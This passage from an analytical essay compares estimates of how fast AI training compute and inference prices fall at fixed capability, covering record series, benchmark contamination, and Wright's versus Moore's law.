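| 10× | 1.4–1.7 and 1.9–2.2 | 12 and 9 |
| 20× | 1.8–2.1 | 8 |
| 40× | 1.7–2.0 | 10 |
| 300× | 1.3–1.6 | 7 |
| 400× | 1.2–1.5 | 9 |

The median rate is tenfold a year. The arithmetic mean is 79-fold because two bands have much higher rates than the rest, and the geometric mean is 15-fold. Those two bands overlap by two-thirds, so their rates may well come from the same few models.

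Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its main result on record series. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line through the records at every fifth point on the index. The median rate of progress was 16-fold a year. The 60-fold rate in the title is a geometric mean, weighted by Scher's judgment of which index levels had the best data.

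One level raises that average considerably. At a score of 45, compute fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, in February 2025, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with roughly a tenth of the compute, though AI methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the rate is still above 3,000-fold because the whole series spans only seven months. Leaving out that level lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

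### Why the estimates differ so much

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Errors in these figures don't cancel out in a series of record-low compute, because an underestimate may set a false record, while an overestimate usually drops out unless that model was the first to reach the capability level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a reduction of about 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries. In the final version, the median is 13-fold a year with only the most reliable compute figures and 70-fold with all of them.

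Whether an estimate should include distilled models depends on what it is meant to measure. These models appear to need little compute because their totals leave out the compute that trained the larger model. Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, has the same effect. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example, and Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, against 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Scher includes such models because anyone trying to catch up can use the same shortcut. An estimate of how fast training methods are improving should exclude them, but developers don't always disclose which models they are. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, including the known ones changes the main estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

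The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress had cut compute 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The choice mattered less for image classifiers, where compute halved every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at ResNet-50's. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes later models look more efficient than they are. Recent models can score higher by reasoning for longer when they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

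| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Text-prediction loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
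| The same, record series | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, median | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× |

The 3-fold to 60-fold range in *The Closing Window* mixes two kinds of measurement, since the low end is Ho and colleagues' average over all models and the high end is Scher's weighted average of records. Anson Ho, first author of both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. His estimate covers all training compute, including the later stages. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organization's work on the subject through September 2026, includes no newer estimate of the overall rate.

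These differences determine what counts as a surprise. Suppose a new model matches a year-old one with a tenth of the training compute. That is exactly on trend by Ho's best guess, but it is 3.3 times less compute than expected by the older threefold rate. It is safest to compare a claim with a trend built the same way, so a forecaster should compare a record with other records at the same capability level.

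### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that training methods have improved nearly this fast. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that better core learning algorithms, not counting the switch to the Transformer, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or at most about 1.4-fold a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Five other design changes that Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and Byrnes allows another factor of two for techniques they did not test.

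Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' method counts one old idea repeatedly, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Suppose the advantage is ten times as large at 2025 sizes as at 2018 sizes. If developers switched in 2018 and then did nothing except train bigger models, Byrnes argues, the method would show a further tenfold gain by 2025, or about 40% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the dependence on scale as proven and concludes that the usual single-rate model is wrong.

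Byrnes makes a different argument against Amodei, who put current progress at about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would make 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable, and he suspects double counting. For example, if a developer runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed and then buys more, the extra communication between chips might cut that figure to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the developer might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips as more compute would be counting it twice. Such gains are also limited, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed.

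Part of this is unfair to Amodei, who guessed fourfold for the present and cited 1.68-fold for 2020. Byrnes responds that Amodei also describes frequent small gains and occasional tenfold ones, which should still compound to at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

### The nanochat check

To test his account, Byrnes turned to nanochat, a public recipe for training a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. It matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts the cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate. But it is a fall in dollars, and Byrnes suggests how it might break down:

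| Source of the saving | Factor | Running total | Yearly rate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 5× | 1.3× |
| Software that uses chips better | 2.5× | 12.5× | 1.4× |
| Better training data | 8× | 100× | 1.9× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 600× | 2.5× |

Byrnes chose plausible values for these factors that multiply to 600 rather than measuring them, so the exercise shows that his account can fit the evidence, not that it is right. The table is still useful because "algorithmic progress" could reasonably mean any of the first three totals.

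*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a post from the team that ran Gundlach's experiments, does a similar calculation for Karpathy's earlier reproduction of the largest version of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. Hardware became about ten times cheaper in the five years after GPT-2's release, and better data and fewer repeated passes through it cut the FLOP about threefold. Using chips better accounts for the remaining factor of a little over two. If hardware were also ten times cheaper in Byrnes's table, software and data would account for a 60-fold improvement instead of 100-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. Some of the post's inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, according to the post itself.

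It also estimates progress from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, and gets about 1.6-fold a year with fixed data and 2.2-fold with better data. These rates are close to Byrnes's, but they come from models about the size of GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

### The replies

Ho accepts much of the criticism in a newsletter published soon after Byrnes revised his post. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain and scaling up a few old ideas explains some of the rest.

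Ho keeps the tenfold estimate anyway. Several methods with different flaws all give rates of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad knowledge test, and Epoch AI calculates that this implies a rate of two- to fivefold a year. Capabilities also rose in the year before the newsletter even though training compute grew little.

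One commenter on Byrnes's post listed 15 innovations that Gundlach's experiments had left out, and Byrnes raised his estimate for core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x. Another pointed out that Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from many dates, which should let them separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. But methods improved and training runs grew so closely together that the separation is unreliable, as Ho and colleagues also say.

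Byrnes's argument that better data hardly affects Ho and colleagues' measure, because it tests text prediction, is weaker. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, while keeping the total amount of data the same, cut the error measure on a Wikipedia-based test from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress lowers that measure by about 10%, so this change in data was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. Better data may therefore account for part of the threefold rate too.

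The argument about scale rests on small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, where they estimated a gain of 2.23-fold a year. Ho would like the test repeated with larger models, better data and the later stages of training.

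## The price of running AI at a fixed capability

Outsiders have to estimate how much compute went into training most AI models, but developers and cloud companies usually publish what they charge to use one, per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Forecasters therefore have more data on prices than on training compute, and the figures are exact. But a price can differ from what it costs the seller to run the model, and it doesn't measure efficiency.

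The price is what a buyer pays. The cost is what the seller spends to produce the answer, much of it on chips. Efficiency depends on how much computation the answer takes. One equation connects them:

price per task = markup × chip cost × overhead × work

The markup is price divided by cost, and it drops below 1 when the seller subsidizes users. Chip cost is the dollar cost of one FLOP of chip capacity. Overhead is the capacity the seller uses for each FLOP the model needs, and it is always above 1 because chips spend some time waiting for data. Work is the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer. Algorithmic progress in the narrow sense lowers only the work, so the price can fall a long way without it.

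### From price list to price series

To build a price series, an analyst keeps each model that reaches a chosen score at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it, the same method used for a record of training compute. Adamczewski (2025) did this for Epoch AI with six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. The token price is an average that weights input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens.

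On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the original GPT-4 scored 33%. The cheapest models to match it were these:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

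Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logs of these prices and found that they fell 40-fold per year. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold. The fitted rate is higher because the price fell 115-fold in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months. Across all the tests and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

### Pricing the whole test

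Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs instead of tokens. They recovered price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and took the lowest price any provider offered. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a test, which came from Epoch AI's records. Each price change added a data point, so 93 models produced 138 points on GPQA Diamond. The other tests were AIME (mock competition problems in mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix).

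They then fitted one equation to each test:

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + error

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The main results leave out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

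| Test | Data points | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, no models left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 1.6× |

The interval for software is so wide that it includes rising prices. The other two intervals are probably too narrow, because the equation treats every point as independent when several may be the same model at different prices. Gundlach and colleagues also dropped cases where a price rose, usually because a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model. That is reasonable, but it biases the results toward faster price declines.

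The rate of price decline also varies widely within a single test. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted a line to the cheapest models in each. They found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold a year in the bottom one. In the 40–60% band, the price of closed models dropped suddenly but the price of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not, so the researchers suspect that competition caused the drop.

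Meanwhile, the price of running the best model of the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times more. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. On the overall trend, a model scoring 50% would have a successor scoring about 79% a year later, but only about 66% if the price of the run stayed the same.

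### Why the estimates differ

The 2025 median of 50-fold is several times the rates in *The Price of Progress*. Gundlach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: they count all the tokens a test uses, their analysis starts later, and they have almost ten times as many models per test.

Price per token is most misleading for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens on a question, so an answer costs half a cent. A newer reasoning model charges $2 per million and uses 10,000 tokens, so an answer costs two cents. The price per token fell fivefold, but the price per answer rose fourfold. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its token price trends for this reason. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test. In the case with the largest gap,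 one measure fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. Differences in token use therefore explain perhaps a factor of two for the models in that analysis.

The second reason looks weaker. Gundlach and colleagues think prices may have fallen unusually fast in the market's first years, which their data don't cover. But when Epoch AI removed all data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch interpreted this as a recent acceleration and cautioned that the fastest declines might not last. But it chose that cutoff after seeing the prices, and a shorter series gives a less reliable slope.

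The estimate that the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell 900-fold per year shows how erratic these rates can be. It rests on four models released within seven months of 2024, priced at $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The price fell 63-fold over that period, and the yearly rate comes from extending the trend line to twelve months. Without the last model, Microsoft's Phi 4, the next models to set a record low price would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same calculation would give about 150-fold per year.

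More models help with that problem, but the two analyses also measure different things. Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each level separately, while the main equation in *The Price of Progress* averages over all levels. The 31-fold fall in that paper's top band is much closer to the 2025 median.

### Prices in 2026

Roodman and Bye published newer estimates for Epoch AI in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, that is a drift of about −2.6, three times as steep as that of DNA sequencing, the fastest of their 53 technologies.

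The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive. A tenfold price drop in a year is therefore slow for a brand-new ability but about twice the expected rate for one that is two years old. This pattern also helps explain the huge rates from 2025, since each of those series began with a model that had just set a new high score.

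The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond reportedly fell 725-fold in under 18 months. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on January 31, 2025, could reach that score for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for $0.0004. According to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI announced Luna on June 26, 2026, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30 it cut both prices by 80%. The 725-fold figure seems to use the lower price, since July 30 is just under 18 months after the o3 model's release. At the launch price, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

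The other factor of five came in five weeks, from a price cut to a model already on sale. OpenAI may have learned to serve Luna more cheaply, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold cut so quickly. Woolf points to competition, noting that without the cut Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against price. Gundlach and colleagues had found only one closed model whose token price changed after release, so analysts could once treat a list price as fixed, but they no longer can.

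Other price measures fell much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or about twofold. The price of the same model fell by only 0.10 log points a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by price tier and found that prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option, so the gap between their results resembles the one between average and record-setting models in training compute.

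| Source | What stays fixed | What the price covers | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Test score | Tokens, cheapest model | 50× (9–900×) |
| Roodman and Bye | Test score | Test question, cheapest model | 13× (75× at first, 4.7× after two years) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score | Whole test run | 5–12× |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Estimated capability | Tokens, whole market | 2.1× |
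| Du | Price tier | Tokens | 1.6–1.9× |
| Zhu, same model | The model itself | Tokens | 1.1× |

The price companies actually pay is a separate measure. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a business-spending company, in which the effective price per token fell 41% between March and September. The drop reflects both cheaper tokens and decisions to use cheaper models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) notes that no single token price captures all activity.

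### What a tenfold fall is made of

Estimating algorithmic progress from falling prices requires removing the effects of changing markups and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the markup effect using open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On the mock AIME, prices fell 11.7-fold a year for all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. The researchers take the ratio, 2.5, as their estimate of the effect of shrinking margins. They then divide the open-weight figure by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.3-fold a year for algorithms. The same method gives 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond.

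The agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence than it appears, because the margin factor is 2.5 on one and 1.15 on the other, even though a model's token price is the same on both. The hardware figure is also slightly off. The cited source has performance per dollar rising about 30% a year, so the divisor should be 1.3, which gives about 3.6-fold. More seriously, the result depends on leaving out models that earlier ones had beaten. With every open-weight model included, the leftover is 1.9-fold on the mock AIME and 0.85-fold on GPQA Diamond, and the latter would mean no progress.

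Suppose the price of a task at a fixed score falls from $10 to $1 in a year. The split below uses made-up but plausible numbers. The hardware figure is the 30% improvement just mentioned. The markup figure lies between the two margin estimates and would mean, for example, that a seller who used to charge 2.5 times cost now charges 1.25 times cost.

| Part | Factor | Price after this step | What an outsider can observe |
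|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3× | $7.69 | Chip prices and rental rates, but often not which chips the seller uses |
| Lower markup or more subsidy | 2× | $3.85 | Almost nothing directly; prices of open-weight models give a hint |
| More efficient serving | 1.5× | $2.56 | Only for open-weight models, by running old and new software on the same chips |
| More efficient model | 2.56× | $1.00 | Tokens per task; FLOP per token only if the design is public |

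The last factor is whatever the others fail to explain, so it includes all their errors. The price would still be $1 if the markup had fallen fourfold and the model had become only 1.3 times as efficient, or if the markup had not changed and the model had become 5.1 times as efficient.

Even the contribution of hardware became hard to estimate in 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell sharply while the rental price of AI chips rose, and attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a seller's chips cost 25% more to rent, the hardware factor is 0.8, so a tenfold fall in price requires a 12.5-fold fall from everything else. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, made the related objection that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part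 of the fall in price is a subsidy, and adding the losses back would make the price decline less steep.

Forecasts of AI research depend on this leftover factor. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the 3.2-fold figure, with its interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, as the rate of efficiency progress, and simulates whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no extra chips or people. They did so in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty in the answer to this rate.

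### Tuning to the test

A price series tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score, on the assumption that the score represents a fixed ability. That assumption can fail when developers train a model on questions like those in the test, or accidentally on the test itself. Epoch AI warned that the use of knowledge about benchmarks in training seemed to have become more common since 2024. A small, cheap model trained this way scores in the same band as larger, more expensive models, so the price of the ability appears to collapse.

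How surprising a price drop looks depends heavily on the capability band in which it is measured. Phi 4 scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-4o, at $0.12 per million tokens. The cheapest earlier model at that level cost $2.19, so the price fell 18-fold in less than three months. But Gemini 1.5 Flash had already scored 39% for $0.13. Had Phi 4 scored 40%, it would have cut the price by only about 8%, which would not have been surprising.

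Other evidence suggests that Phi 4's general ability was lower than its 53% on GPQA Diamond implies. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, Phi 4 rated below GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, although it had equaled GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beaten GPT-4 Turbo by three points. It rated at least as high as the original GPT-4, but Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had done that two months earlier for $0.07, so Phi 4 set no price record at any of the Arena levels that Epoch AI tracked. This doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned Phi 4 to GPQA Diamond, because people in the Arena also reward style, and a model built mainly for science and mathematics could deserve its GPQA Diamond score.

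Phi 4 also only just counted as a match for GPT-4o, scoring exactly the 53% it needed. When Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those of Artificial Analysis for 33 evaluations, they differed by 2.9 points on average. One point less would have removed Phi 4 from the series and cut the 900-fold rate to about 150-fold. Phi 4 sets the final price in nine of the 21 series in that analysis.

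A suspicious price can be checked against several tests, preferably including new questions that no developer has seen, but agreement on how the models rank doesn't show that the price trend is right. When Zhu removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. The yearly rate of price decline still changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the 0.73 measured with the full set of benchmarks. A price index depends on how far apart models are as well as on their order. If leaked questions raise a cheap model's score from well below an expensive model's to just below it, the ranking stays the same, but the cheap model looks like nearly the same product for much less money.

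## Whether progress follows time or investment

Every trend so far has plotted cost or compute against the calendar. But AI gets cheaper because people pay for research, chips and production, not because time passes. When they spend at an unusual rate, a new model can be far off the calendar trend and still cost about what one would expect from the spending. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether progress follows time or investment.

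### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law ties cost to time:

log cost = constant + μt

Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production, meaning all the units that anyone has made so far:

log cost = constant − w·log(cumulative production)

In 1936, after studying airplane manufacture, Theodore Wright proposed that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The price of solar panels has fallen roughly in proportion to cumulative production raised to the power −0.38, so each doubling has cut it by about 23%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Under Moore's law, which ties progress to time, the price would fall just as fast however many panels the factories made.

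Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. At each past date, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. They dropped one formula, which combined time and cumulative production, because it fitted the past well but forecast badly. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

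Wright's law forecast best, by a small margin. With any of the five formulas, forecasts typically missed by a factor of about 1.5 at ten years and nearly 3 at twenty. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison with the random-walk method on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. It left out DNA sequencing, which lacked production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. The researchers fitted each forecast to six years of data and gave the Wright's law forecasts the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the random walk, mainly at the longest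 horizons, where there were few forecasts.

### Why the two laws are hard to separate

Suppose the log of cumulative production grows by a steady amount g each year. Then it equals a constant plus gt, and putting that into Wright's law gives

log cost = constant − wgt

If production grows at a steady exponential rate g, Wright's law with exponent w becomes Moore's law with a drift of −wg. D. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and most production records come close to steady growth. The table uses figures from the 51-technology study.

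| Technology | Yearly growth in log cumulative production (g) | Volatility of that growth | w | Drift implied by Wright's law (−wg) | Actual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.85 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.91 | −0.55 | −0.59 |
| Solar panels | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Laser diodes | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.27 | −0.22 | −0.29 |

The match is close for the technologies whose production grew steadily and poor for laser diodes, whose production grew erratically. Cumulative production is also smoother than production itself, because one bad year barely changes a running total, and a smooth series that rises every year is hard to distinguish from a time trend. If production grows by about 10% a year, the swings in the growth of the total are about a fifth as large as the swings in production.

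The laws can be told apart only when production does not grow exponentially. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during World War II, which rose sharply, leveled off and then dropped. In ordinary markets, lower prices raise sales, so causation between production and cost could run in either direction. Wartime orders avoid this problem because they depended more on battlefield needs than on price.

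"Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?" uses 152 monthly records of labor productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data for more than 500 products. Output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the next spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. Across the data, experience and time each explained about half of the decline in costs. The effect of experience varied so much between products that the paper recommends checking a product's own history before relying on that effect.

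### Compute as AI's measure of experience

AI has no obvious unit of production. Tokens served would be a natural choice for studying the price of running a model, but most researchers use computing power to study training methods. Compute has grown about as steadily as transistor production, so it is again hard to tell whether progress follows time or investment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

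Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute matters far more at the frontier than shared improvements in methods. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over their sample period, while the efficiency gain shared across the field was 7.5-fold. Growth in compute may also explain part of that efficiency gain.

Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, compounded from 2012 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that improvement from its parts, measuring each part as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. Earlier work mostly treated f as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to change with C.

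They started with a small modern Transformer and swapped individual parts of its design and training recipe for alternatives, including older ones. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into pieces) raises the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

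Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's loss, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, and fitted the rest to a power of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because of this difference, the Transformer's compute advantage grows with the size of the training run, slightly more than doubling for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. A Transformer without the post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any size.

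The other change that depends on scale is how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into a bigger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team working with a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this switch rather than measuring it. The gain is small in the range that Kaplan's team tested and grows beyond that range.

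Extrapolated to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any size | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year and falls short of Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

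If this is right, both big changes fit Byrnes's argument that a single old idea can look like steady progress as training runs grow. Training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year. The measured rate of progress also depends on which method the models are compared with. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. A forecaster who extends the LSTM comparison could therefore predict rapid progress even though next year's models would be no more efficient than this year's.

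The 2023 training runs were tens of thousands of times larger than the experiments, so small errors in the exponents grow in the extrapolation. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that finding is firmer than the size of the gain. Their analysis stops at innovations from 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

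Economists often estimate how much capability a better algorithm adds by measuring how much capability extra compute adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this shortcut works only if algorithmic gains are the same at every scale.

### A model in which research compute drives algorithms

Compute can also drive progress by paying for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. They wanted to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. It depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A improves according to

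dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, so in the long run algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. In a version where research also depends on staff numbers, which keep growing, the fall is about 45%.

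To check the link between compute and time horizon, the researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, since each family uses the same methods at several sizes. One slope fitted both families fairly well, explaining about 91% of the variation, although the trend flattened for the largest models. The same framework puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

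They then used OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of its compute slows around 2028. Under those projections, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the calendar trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The derivation is weaker evidence for the compute explanation than it may seem, because it starts from the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, which a calendar trend fits equally well. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. Time horizons doubled every seven months when the researchers wrote, but METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. In the model, that speedup would require compute growth to nearly double, and METR doubts that compute explains the faster progress of Anthropic's models.

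### One point, two forecasts

Nagy and colleagues describe how the two laws could be distinguished. If solar panel production suddenly began growing faster, prices would fall faster under Wright's law but at the old rate under Moore's law. Their database contained no such cases.

In the toy series from the start, matching a fixed capability cost $100, then $33, then $11 in successive years. Suppose the industry's cumulative compute grew fivefold each year. The natural log of cost fell by 1.10 a year while that of compute rose by 1.61, so w is 1.10 / 1.61, or about 0.68.

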